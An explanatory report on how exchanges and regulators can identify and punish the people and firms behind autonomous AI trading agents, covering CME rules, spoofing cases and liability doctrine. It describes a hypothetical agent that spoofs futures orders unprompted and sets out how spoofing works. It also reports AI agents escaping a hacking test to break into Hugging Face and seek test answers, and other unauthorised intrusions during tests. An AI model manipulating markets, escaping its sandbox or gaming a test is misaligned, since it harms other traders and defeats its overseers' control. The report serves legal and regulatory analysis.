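# Identifying and sanctioning the people and firms behind autonomous AI agents

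## Agents, principals and the venues that can punish them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as placing orders on an exchange or listing goods for sale, without a person approving each one. Most of today's agents consist of a language model with access to software tools. The user types an instruction in ordinary English, and the model plans the steps and carries them out. Exchanges and marketplaces wrote their rules of conduct for human traders and companies, who have names, bank accounts and usually a wish to keep doing business there. An agent has none of these unless someone supplies them, and its owner can start another copy within seconds. A penalty for breaking the rules therefore has to fall on a person or firm, which someone must first identify.

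An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. A venue is an exchange, platform or marketplace that admits participants under rules and can penalise them. The account holder is the person or firm in whose name the agent's account is held, either at the venue or at a broker that gives access to it. The term "principal" comes from law, where an "agent" is a person or firm with authority to act for someone else. How far the law about human agents applies to software is disputed.

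Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes an ordinary case. A customer of Robinhood, an American broker (a firm that passes its customers' orders on to the markets), picks a model made by OpenAI or Anthropic and tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford shares. The customer is both principal and account holder, so the order is clearly theirs. There are arguably two providers, since Robinhood supplies the agent and another company supplies the model inside it. It is harder to say whose order it was when the principal and the account holder are different, for instance when an employee runs an agent on the employer's account, or when one company trades through another's account.

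### Where agents already trade and shop

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents in May, warning that orders might be placed without the customer's "direct input on each transaction". Roberts reports that by late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their agents, and the company was starting to offer a simpler, built-in agent to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 transactions per account per day, so the count probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as trades.

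The sums managed by AI agents are still small. In 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's October call with investors, the chief executive Vlad Tenev puts the money in agent-managed accounts at more than $250 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested 14 American brokers and found that seven had built official connections between AI agents and live accounts, all launched in 2026. Some of the seven hold every order until the customer confirms it, while others let the agent trade unattended.

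Shopping agents are much less widely used. More than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing and technology consultancy Accenture Song, gives a less precise figure of under 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and the following Monday (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Oteh thinks the share could reach 10% next year. If Manic's count holds for the whole market, that would require a roughly six-hundredfold rise in twelve months, which seems unlikely. For now, financial markets are where an agent can do serious damage while subject to rules set by someone else.

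### What a venue can do to a rule-breaker

A sanction is a penalty that a venue imposes for a breach of its rules. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs one of the world's largest markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. *Enforcement of Rules*, the disciplinary chapter of its rulebook, lists many sanctions, and four kinds matter most for agents.

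The exchange can fine a rule-breaker up to $5 million for each violation. It can also order disgorgement (the return of gains). Gains include profits that exist only on paper, losses the rule-breaker avoided, and benefits that went to another party. Under a separate power, restitution, the exchange can make the rule-breaker compensate whoever lost money. It can also suspend a participant, expel a member permanently, or terminate a non-member's access to its markets.

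These sanctions follow a hearing or a settlement. The exchange's chief regulatory officer can also cut off a participant's access before the hearing if there are substantial reasons to think the market needs immediate protection. The block lasts up to 60 days, and the officer can extend it once for up to 60 more without the participant's agreement. This may be the most useful power on the list against software that trades all day.

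Actual penalties are far below the maximum. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counts 846 notices from 2018 to 2024. All but 41 carried a monetary penalty, and the median fine was $40,000. The exchange often combines sanctions. FX News Group's *CME Group fines, suspends trader for alleged rule violations* reports a settlement in which a trader paid $55,000 and lost direct access for two months. According to the disciplinary panel, he arranged a trade between his own account and his employer's to move money to himself, then made false statements to the exchange's staff. He neither admitted nor denied this.

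Courts and regulators also punish market abuse. Their authority comes from statute, so it covers people who never agreed to a venue's rules. In American futures markets the regulator is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which can sue a trader over the same orders that led the exchange to fine him. Prosecutors can also seek prison sentences. These penalties are often called sanctions, but government sanctions lists are different. A government can list people, firms or whole organisations whether or not they have broken a venue's rules, usually for reasons of foreign policy or national security, and forbid others to deal with them. Most parties that break a venue's rules are never listed.

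### Why everything depends on recognising who comes back

An exchange's authority over traders begins with their consent. Under the CME's Rule 418, anyone who starts or executes a transaction on the exchange, directly or through a broker, consents to its jurisdiction and rules by doing so, without having to sign anything. So does anyone for whose benefit another person makes the trade. American law supports this arrangement, and a trader disciplined by the exchange may be able to appeal to the CFTC. An ordinary online marketplace usually has only its terms of service and its control over who may have an account.

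A venue can punish a participant only through what it controls, chiefly the participant's money on deposit and the prospect of trading there again. If a trader has already withdrawn the money and doesn't pay a fine, the CME denies them all direct and indirect access until they pay. This works well on a firm that needs the market, but it has very little effect on someone who doesn't plan to return or can return under another name. The fine therefore depends in part on the threat of exclusion, which works only if the exchange can recognize the excluded party.

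The CME relies on names to track people and firms with disciplinary records. It publishes the name of each party it disciplines, with the rule broken and the penalty, in an online database. The notice also goes into a database at the National Futures Association, the American industry's self-regulatory body. Expulsion from another exchange is an offence under the CME's rules, so a trader's bad record in one market can count against them in another.

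Banning a single agent from an exchange achieves little, because its operator can carry on with another. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that an operator can fork an agent into separate versions, clone it exactly or merge it with another, and they want identification schemes that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. For a ban to work, the exchange needs at least a "thin identity", the literature's term for a link from an agent's action to a responsible person or firm. It needs this link whether or not anyone can also tell one agent from another.

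### Ana's trading agent

An invented case illustrates the difficulties. Ana owns a small company that trades futures through a broker. She sets up an agent on the company's account, tells it to make as much profit as it can, and stops looking at individual orders.

One morning the agent has 20 contracts to sell. It places orders to buy 500 contracts at prices slightly below the highest bid from any other buyer, where nobody is likely to accept them immediately. Other traders, many of them also automated, see what looks like a surge of demand and raise their own bids. The agent sells its 20 contracts at the higher price and cancels the 500 buy orders, all within a second or two. If the price has risen by two of the market's minimum steps, each worth $12.50 per contract, Ana's company has made an extra $500 and the buyers have paid $500 too much. Traders call this spoofing, which means placing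 orders intending to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. It is illegal in the United States, and in Cornerstone Research's count it was the most common category of violation, with 204 actions.

The exchange notices the pattern, traces the orders through the broker to Ana's company and bans the company from its markets. A week later a copy of the agent, with the same model and instructions, starts trading through the account of a second company, which has a different director and a clean record.

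The trading set-up is plausible. The American broker tastytrade lets customers connect AI models to accounts that trade futures. It says the account owner must confirm every trade, but Inskip found that an unattended agent can complete the confirmation step itself. Webull, another broker Inskip tested, also lets agents trade futures, and the version of its software that runs on the customer's own computer lets them place orders directly.

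An exchange that wants to fine someone for the spoofing has to decide whose act it was. Ana never asked for it and may not know what spoofing is. The American ban on spoofing depends on the trader's intention to cancel, and LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that legal tests of this kind become harder to apply when no individual formed the intent. One could hold the company responsible regardless of anyone's intent, because it chose to run the agent and kept the profits. One could also hold the provider responsible, because it built the agent.

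The exchange also has to work out who is behind the second account. Ana may control the second company through a relative, or she may have sold the agent to a friend. The company may also belong to a stranger who bought the same product from the same provider and gave it the same obvious instruction to make money. The orders could look identical in all three cases, so similar trading is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove common ownership. Rule 418 already covers Ana if the second company trades for her benefit, but the exchange has no way of knowing whether it does. Agents can sometimes be traced. Hadfield and colleagues mention an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face that was eventually traced to OpenAI, and they warn that an operator who hides the evidence would be harder to find.

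It also matters what the agent was allowed to do. Ana might say that she had forbidden large orders and that the agent disobeyed. That could affect how much blame she deserves and whether the provider should share it. But if the only record of her instructions is a file she can edit on her own computer, the exchange has little more than her word. Banks have started to worry about the same problem. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, the business-services arm of the Chinese group Ant, on what a bank should ask about an agent: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

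Bian's list leaves out whether a penalty would change Ana's behaviour, which determines whether the rest is worth the effort. If the agent repeats its trick forty times a day, it brings in $20,000 a day, and the CME's median fine equals two days' takings. An order to return the gains would cost her more, if the exchange can find her and the money is still there. She might then rein the agent in, or decide that setting up a new company would cost less than making the agent behave.

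## When an agent's act counts as its principal's act

If Ana's agent had merely bought 20 contracts at a bad price, her company would have to pay for them, even though software placed the order. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for spoofing, because the offence requires a state of mind as well as an order. American law has fairly clear rules on who owes the money when software makes a contract, but no clear rule on who is guilty when software does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

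### Contracts made by software

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the American states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York has adopted it. The act's term "electronic agent" covers any program used to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms. In their commentary, the drafters describe the program as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left the courts to decide how the act should treat them.

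In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It deals directly with software that acts in ways its owner didn't expect. The parties can agree in advance on how to decide who an act by the software belongs to. If they haven't, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.

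The model law's exception for unexpected actions is narrow. Suppose a shop's agent offers a $2,000 laptop for $2. The buyer can't hold the shop to that price if the shop could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer knew or should have known this. If the agent misjudges demand and offers the laptop for $1,700, the buyer has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the shop must sell.

Brokers also assign responsibility by contract. Robinhood's terms treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, and the customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades. A contract can determine which of the two parties bears a loss, but it can't make the customer guilty of an offence, and it doesn't bind the CFTC or the traders who lost money to a spoofed order. LexBlog therefore reads too much into the terms when it takes them to suggest that the customer also answers for any civil, regulatory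 or criminal violation.

### When the software exceeds its instructions

The word "agent" is misleading here, because legal agency requires two persons who agree that one will act under the other's control. Unlike a human agent, software can't consent, owes the principal no loyalty and has no money to pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, therefore treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

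The difference between a human agent and software matters most when the agent exceeds its instructions. If Ana tells a human broker to buy at most 100 contracts and he buys 500, her company must pay if it led the seller to believe he had the authority, or if it later accepts the trade. Otherwise the seller can claim against the broker personally. If her software buys the 500, the company must pay, because it can't plead that a tool exceeded its authority. At best, it can recover some of its loss from the software's provider.

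The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White have argued for applying agency law to software by analogy. Ana would then have a new defence if she could prove what she had authorised, but the seller would still have no one else to sue. The other party to a trade is therefore better off if courts keep treating the software as a tool.

In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly said that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent for not making sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision binds no other court, but few judges seem likely to decide otherwise.

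Negligence would be less useful to the traders whom Ana's agent deceived. They would have to show that her company owed them a duty of care, and American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

Employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, sometimes even against orders. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or respondeat superior. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs American futures markets, likewise makes a firm liable for what any "official, agent, or other person" does for it within the scope of the job.

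Cline (2026), a lawyer at an AI company who sent the CFTC a public comment on the subject, argues that respondeat superior can't be extended to software, because software isn't employed and has no scope of authority. A court could perhaps extend it anyway. A bigger obstacle is that vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong another has committed. If software can't commit spoofing, Ana's company isn't liable under this doctrine.

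### The argument that nobody is guilty

Cline's name for the difficulty is the "intent gap". As it applies to Ana, the argument runs:

1. Spoofing requires an intention to cancel an order before anyone trades against it.
2. The agent chose to place the orders and to cancel them.
3. No human formed the intention to cancel them.
4. Therefore nobody committed the offence.

Premise 1 is right about the statute, and the CFTC added in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. But the CFTC can bring other charges over the same orders under its Rule 180.1, which prohibits using a manipulative device intentionally or recklessly. American courts call conduct reckless when it departs so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing.

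On the first morning Ana probably falls short of that. She was careless, but she had no reason to expect spoofing. How long other principals can say the same depends on how often agents turn to manipulation when told only to make money. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) mentions academic studies in which AI agents found collusive and manipulative strategies without human direction.

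Cline describes two more experiments. Xintong Wang and colleagues found that spoofing was profitable in a simulated market whose other traders learned from the order book (the list of outstanding bids and offers). Megan Shearer and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error with a numerical reward, to produce agents that manipulated a financial benchmark. These experiments show that software can find such strategies, but not how often a language model trading through a retail broker would do so. As such evidence accumulates, principals will find it harder to claim that they didn't expect their agents to manipulate markets.

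### Coscia, who ordered the program

Premise 2 is true of Ana's agent, but in a sense it was also true of the program in the best-known spoofing prosecution. Michael Coscia ran the trading firm Panther Energy Trading. In 2011 he hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write software that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to trade against them. It placed thousands of orders, far too fast for Coscia to have thought about any particular one.

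The CFTC settled with Coscia and his firm in 2013. They paid a $1.4 million penalty, gave back $1.4 million in profits and accepted a one-year trading ban. Prosecutors then charged Coscia over the same trading. A Chicago jury convicted him in November 2015 under an anti-spoofing provision that Congress passed in 2010. The CLS Blue Sky Blog called it a case of first impression, meaning one without precedent. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction in August 2017.

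The appeals court relied on Park's testimony that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work like a decoy, and on trading records that fitted this account. On the CME, traders had filled about 36% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Coscia argued that honest traders also use software that cancels orders automatically. The judges answered that honest traders intend their orders to be filled under certain conditions, whereas he had designed his to avoid being filled.

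So the law doesn't require a human to intend each cancellation as it happens. Coscia's intent when he commissioned the program was enough to cover every order it later placed. Ana is protected because she never specified the strategy. Her agent's trading records might look as damning as Coscia's, but they wouldn't prove that she knew what the agent was doing.

### Thakkar, who wrote one for somebody else

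Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote custom trading software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. One of its functions made an order less likely to trade by moving it to the back of the queue whenever other orders arrived at the same price. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing.

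At the trial in Chicago in April 2019, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because the prosecution hadn't shown that he and Sarao had any agreement to spoof. The jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped them later that month rather than try him again. The CFTC's lawsuit ended in 2020 with a consent order under which the company paid $72,600.

A hung jury sets no precedent, so the case offers only limited guidance. Still, Thakkar had dealt with a spoofer and built the feature the spoofer asked for, while a company like OpenAI sells a general-purpose model to millions of people and knows nothing about most of their trades. If prosecutors couldn't convict Thakkar, they would probably find it even harder to convict the provider of Ana's agent of helping her spoof. The CFTC's result suggests that civil claims against a supplier are more promising.

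### Did no human really intend it?

Premise 3 depends partly on evidence, so an investigator should read the instructions, the test results and the agent's logs before accepting it. In ordinary cases, people often leave evidence of their intent. The American government's recent spoofing case against a fund founder named Wang rested on "unusually candid evidence of intent and concealment", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Parallel DOJ and SEC Spoofing Actions*. Ana may have written nothing worse than "make as much profit as you can". But many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and if she had read a log describing the plan and let the agent carry on, her claim to have had no such intention would be hard to believe.

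Ana might also have avoided the logs on purpose. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person counts as knowing a fact if they believed it highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Cline thinks the doctrine fails here because an engineer who sets a system's goal may never have imagined that the system would manipulate the market.

That seems right for a first offence but much weaker for a second. Once the exchange has told Ana what her agent did, she can't plausibly claim to be surprised if a copy with the same instructions does it again. So the intent gap mostly concerns principals who have had no warning. It could reopen if Ana switched to a new model that found a different trick, or if the exchange couldn't show that the second account was hers.

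Larger firms have another way to avoid liability, because the relevant knowledge may be scattered among their staff. One employee may have seen that the agent cancels nearly all its large orders, while another keeps it running because of the profits. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) reports a securities case in which the court told the jury that a company has a guilty state of mind only if "a single corporate official" has it. But in 1987 a federal appeals court in Boston allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew. A trading firm that divides the work of running its agents finely enough would do much better under the single-official rule.

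In 2020 a majority of Singapore's highest court judged trades made by programs on both sides according to what the seller's programmer knew and intended. In 2017 a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange called Quoine had led a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had written in that price for when the program could find no market data. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 was exploiting. The majority found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, and ruled for B2C2.

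The Singapore judges could reason this way because B2C2's program was deterministic, so it did only what the programmer had specified. The same approach would work on Coscia's program. But nobody wrote down the strategy Ana's agent used, and a court that examined its programmers' state of mind would probably find nothing about spoofing.

A court might be able to use the agent's own intent instead. Jones Walker, a law firm, describes Gervais and Nay's case for understanding intent "functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer intent from conduct, and they already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. By that standard, an agent intends to cancel its orders if it repeatedly places large ones, cancels them and profits from the price movement.

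The corporate comparison is weaker than it looks, because courts normally attribute to a company what some human inside it intended, and in Ana's case no human had the intention. A court that accepted the functional view would also need a reason to attribute the agent's intention to Ana, which raises the problem with vicarious liability again. Congress could supply that reason by statute, but a judge in a criminal case would be wary of inventing one.

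Cline would look earlier for the human fault, which she calls "upstream scienter" (scienter is the legal term for a guilty state of mind). She points to the decisions about what goal to give the system and how to train it, and the decision to run it on a live market without monitoring or an off switch. Firms that kept records of these decisions and tested for manipulation would get a presumption in their favour, which the CFTC could rebut.

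This list of things to investigate is sensible and divides the blame reasonably well. Ana didn't train the model, so she would answer for the goal she set and for leaving the agent unwatched, while the provider would answer for the training. The legal basis is weaker. Cline would apply the statute's words "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" where manipulation was foreseeable, but failing to prevent foreseeable harm is ordinarily called negligence. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that nearly identical words in securities law require more than negligence, and the CFTC's provision is modelled on that law.

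### What remains if nobody intended to spoof

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies to only one offence. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* suggests that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes when they can't prove a guilty mind. The CFTC already has a suitable rule, Rule 166.3, which requires registered firms to supervise diligently how their staff handle customers' accounts and other registered business. The CFTC can enforce this rule without proving any other violation, so it needn't show that anyone intended to spoof. If an employee of a registered firm left an agent running unwatched, the firm could be liable for that alone.

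The weakness of Rule 166.3 is that it applies only to registrants, and a company that trades only its own money, as Ana's does, often does not need to register. Her broker is registered but would say that it was passing on a customer's orders and had controls in place.

Strict liability, meaning liability regardless of intent or care, would cover Ana directly. But legislators can't simply delete the intent requirement from the ban on spoofing. Honest traders cancel most of their orders on electronic markets, because prices move and good offers quickly become bad ones. Intent separates these traders from Coscia. A strict rule would have to describe the forbidden pattern by its outward features, such as repeatedly cancelling large orders just after a small order on the other side has traded, and traders would soon design agents to stay just outside it.

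A milder version presumes fault and lets the defendant rebut it. A 2023 Senate bill that Congress didn't pass, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, would have made anyone who deploys an AI system liable for its violations of securities law unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. This approach would suit Ana's case, since she took no such steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

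In a real case from July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without human instruction. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and said it didn't know which models were responsible. Cameron notes in *The five-day gap* that five days passed before OpenAI announced that the models were its own. The firm was identified chiefly because it came forward.

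OpenAI (2026) said it was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models went outside the test environment to find the answers to the test. Saul Ewing's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident* stresses that nobody instructed them to attack an outside company. But OpenAI did instruct them to hack, so it is in a worse position than Ana, who asked only for profit.

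The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, raises much the same problem about intent as the spoofing ban. Alston & Bird (2026) say that a human who knowingly broke into a system this way would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raise the same doubt about a company's liability. They add that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that British legislation dating from 1990 may not make it an offence to release a harmful system recklessly or negligently.

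Before the attack, Joseph Hall of the law firm Davis Polk argued in *Agentic AI and securities law* that enforcement depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". After it, he asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators would respond to a similar incident in those markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person was behind a financial crime.

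One substitute is to sue over what the humans did beforehand, as the lawsuits against OpenAI do. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called that suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

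California's attorney general followed in November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which generally requires no proof of intent, and under public nuisance law. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, but it didn't deny in that reply that the agents were its own.

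Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways, and the figure could be much higher. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order to stop the practices. The order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

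### What the CFTC has left open

No court has yet applied any of this to an agent that spoofed. The CFTC could reduce the uncertainty by explaining how it reads its own rules. In December 2024, its staff published Staff Letter 24-17, which reminds exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms that existing requirements apply when they use AI. But as LexBlog points out, the letter does not address how the intent required for spoofing or manipulation applies to an autonomous system. Someone in Ana's position can't learn from it whether she, her company or the provider would be liable.

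A later staff letter, 26-08 of March 2026, covers prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events. It bases its assessment of manipulation risk largely on how easily "any single actor" could move the result. Cline objects that many agents with similar training could together push a price without any of them planning to. In that case, even a perfect record of who owned each agent might not reveal a culprit. LexBlog's lawyers, writing after Robinhood opened its platform to agents in May 2026, were still waiting for guidance or an enforcement case that would settle who is liable.

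Hall wants Congress to act promptly so that regulators don't have to work out the rules through years of lawsuits, as they did with cryptocurrency. Until it does, the CFTC's easiest case over an unsupervised agent is against a registered firm that should have been supervising it. Exchanges can go further and require supervision from traders who never register with the CFTC, because exchange rules rest on consent.

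## Who is fined or excluded when an agent breaks exchange rules

The CME already requires this kind of supervision. Under its Rule 432.W, anyone who trades on its markets commits an offence if they fail to "diligently supervise" their employees and agents. NYMEX's *Issuance of CME Group Market Regulation Advisory Notice RA2403-5* (2024) reproduces a notice to traders explaining that the exchange counts automated trading systems as agents. NYMEX is one of the group's four exchanges, which share these rules. The duty covers traders who are neither members of the exchange nor registered with the CFTC, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, so it applies to Ana's company. The exchange must identify who should have been supervising, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to spoof.

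### From the agent to the exchange

Suppose an agent decides to buy one futures contract. It uses the account's key or login to send the order to its principal's broker through the broker's API (the interface that lets other software use the broker's systems). The broker knows the account holder's name because it had to check their identity before opening the account. The broker passes the order to a clearing member, a firm that guarantees its customers' trades to the exchange's clearing house. Many large brokers are clearing members themselves. The order then reaches Globex, the CME's electronic trading system, which matches it with a seller.

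Buyers and sellers on Globex are anonymous to each other, but the exchange can identify them because Rule 576 requires every order to carry an operator ID, a code of 2 to 18 characters. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) assigns the ID for an automated system to the person running and monitoring the system at that moment, or to a team if several people do this together. The ID therefore changes when the night shift takes over, even though the software stays the same. The person who pays for the system and makes the main decisions about it can't be listed as the head of every shift.

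The operator ID identifies a person. The only information about the software is a separate marker that shows whether the order was manual or automated. One person can run any number of systems, as long as they can monitor them all effectively, and the rule doesn't require a different ID for each.

The exchange often has to ask for the name behind the code, because it requires advance registration mainly from members, their staff and traders who pay reduced fees. For everyone else, the clearing member must keep the records for five years and supply the name immediately on request. Some brokers pool their customers' trades in an omnibus account, and the clearing member may not know who those customers are. It must then be able to get the name from the broker or make the broker hand it over.

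Nearly everyone on this path has consented to the exchange's jurisdiction under Rule 418, which also covers any broker that charges a commission. The AI model's provider is probably outside the rule, since it neither places the order nor takes a commission on it. The exchange's staff may treat a trader's outside vendors as the trader's agents, which makes the trader responsible for what those vendors do but does not let the exchange fine the vendors.

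Brokers and clearing members have a lighter duty than the trader. Rule 432.W doesn't require them to monitor their customers' trading. But once they are on notice that a customer may have broken a rule, they must take reasonable measures, and the exchange can discipline them if they do nothing. National Law Review reports that the exchange's staff do not consider a member firm strictly liable for an automated system its customer operates. If the exchange bans a customer, the broker must cut off that customer's access.

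### What counts as supervision

A companion rule, Rule 433, goes further than Rule 432.W. According to CME Group's *Supervisory Responsibilities for Employees* (2015), it treats whatever an agent does for a party "within the scope of his employment or office" as the party's own act. The exchange calls this strict liability and applies it to automated systems, although software has no employment or office. The rule attributes the orders to the party, but it doesn't obviously establish the intent to cancel that makes an order a spoof, so failure to supervise is the easier charge.

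The exchange expects traders to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and correct violations. What is reasonable depends on the size of the business, so a one-person firm doesn't need a compliance department like a trading bank's. But the notice lists 19 kinds of failure that the exchange has punished, and several describe how people casually use AI agents. These include putting an automated system into the market without testing it, having no alerts or controls to stop it, letting it "operate unattended", and restarting it after a malfunction without finding the cause.

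Someone who leaves an agent trading futures overnight while they sleep has therefore probably broken the rules, even if the agent does nothing wrong. The operator ID is also a problem, because no one can properly be named on the orders while the system is unmonitored. A person who wants to use their own ID around the clock must be able to show that they have an effective means of monitoring the system at all times. It is unclear whether phone alerts after each trade would be enough, since an agent could finish spoofing before its owner responded.

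The exchange has also considered more sophisticated technology. Whatever system a trader uses, they need records good enough to reconstruct its "decisions made or actions taken". An investigator can read the code of a program like Coscia's. A trader using a language model can save the instructions it was given, its orders and any reasoning it wrote down, but that reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its decision. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit afterwards.

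Compliance may depend heavily on how the CME interprets the word "or" in its requirement. If a record of actions is enough, anyone with a decent log can comply. If the exchange also requires a record of decisions, it is doubtful that anyone running a language model on its markets can fully comply.

### What exchanges have fined people for

National Law Review describes an older case in which a programming error caused a trading firm's automated system to send the exchange more than 27,000 resend requests in one day. Firms use these requests to get another copy of messages that their computers appear to have missed. The requests stopped only when the exchange closed all of the firm's ports. The exchange fined the firm $125,000 for poor supervision, even though the firm had nothing to gain from the error.

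Under the current rules, resend requests are administrative messages and carry no operator ID, so an exchange dealing with the same fault today would have to identify the firm by its connection. This is easy when a firm has its own line to the exchange, and harder when thousands of customers share their broker's line.

The exchange has also used Rule 432.W against careless supervision of people. FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules* describes a man who let an employee enter orders under his operator ID for at least eleven weeks in 2021. According to the charges, he also had no proper policies against front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming). Rule 576 makes lending an ID an offence in itself, and it should, because the ID is the exchange's main way to link an order to a person.

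FX News Group's *CME fines ADM Investor Services for deficient supervision of employees and agents* reports that CME fined the broker $450,000, which also covered a companion case. The firm had failed to monitor requests to change or transfer trades between accounts, and the abuse continued for several years despite customer complaints. A broker that ignored repeated warnings about a customer's agent might expect similar treatment.

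An exchange can also act before any regulator does. In February 2026, Kalshi, a prediction market that the CFTC regulates as an exchange, announced penalties against two traders. One, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, had traded on markets about the channel he worked for. Kalshi suspended him for two years and made him pay about $20,400, including $5,400 in profits. The other, a candidate for governor of California, had bet on his own candidacy. Kalshi suspended him for five years and made him pay about $2,250. The CFTC publicised both cases afterwards and reminded traders that it could bring its own.

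None of these cases involved an AI agent. Kalshi's two traders were people, and the system that sent 27,000 requests was ordinary software with a bug. Kalshi's cases depended entirely on knowing who the traders were, because anyone else could have made the same bets legally. If the editor had used an agent on a friend's account, the bets would have looked like lucky bets by a stranger.

### India's labels for algorithms

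India's regulator has tried to identify the software as well as the person. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, which sets rules for ordinary investors who trade automatically through a broker's API. It requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. Brokers must get the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to customers, and again whenever the algorithm changes.

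SEBI left the details to the exchanges and the industry, which settled on a threshold of ten orders per second. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, published by the National Stock Exchange of India, makes clear that slower algorithms don't escape labelling. The exchange treats every order that a customer sends through an API as algorithmic. Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular* (2025), written by one of the country's largest brokers, explains what the labels contain. The main differences are these:

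| Source of the algorithm | Registration with the exchange | Label on its orders |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, up to ten orders per second | Not required | A generic ID |
| The customer, above ten orders per second | Required, through the broker | The algorithm's own ID |
| The broker or an outside provider, at any speed | Required | The algorithm's own ID |

The threshold applies separately to each exchange and market segment. According to Zerodha, customers can't get around it by opening several API connections, because each person may use only one for an unregistered algorithm.

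A customer who runs their own algorithm also needs a static IP address, which is a fixed number that identifies their internet connection. Many home connections have addresses that change from time to time. The broker accepts the customer's orders only if they come from the fixed address with that customer's key. An outside provider's algorithm must run on the broker's servers, so its orders come from the broker's address.

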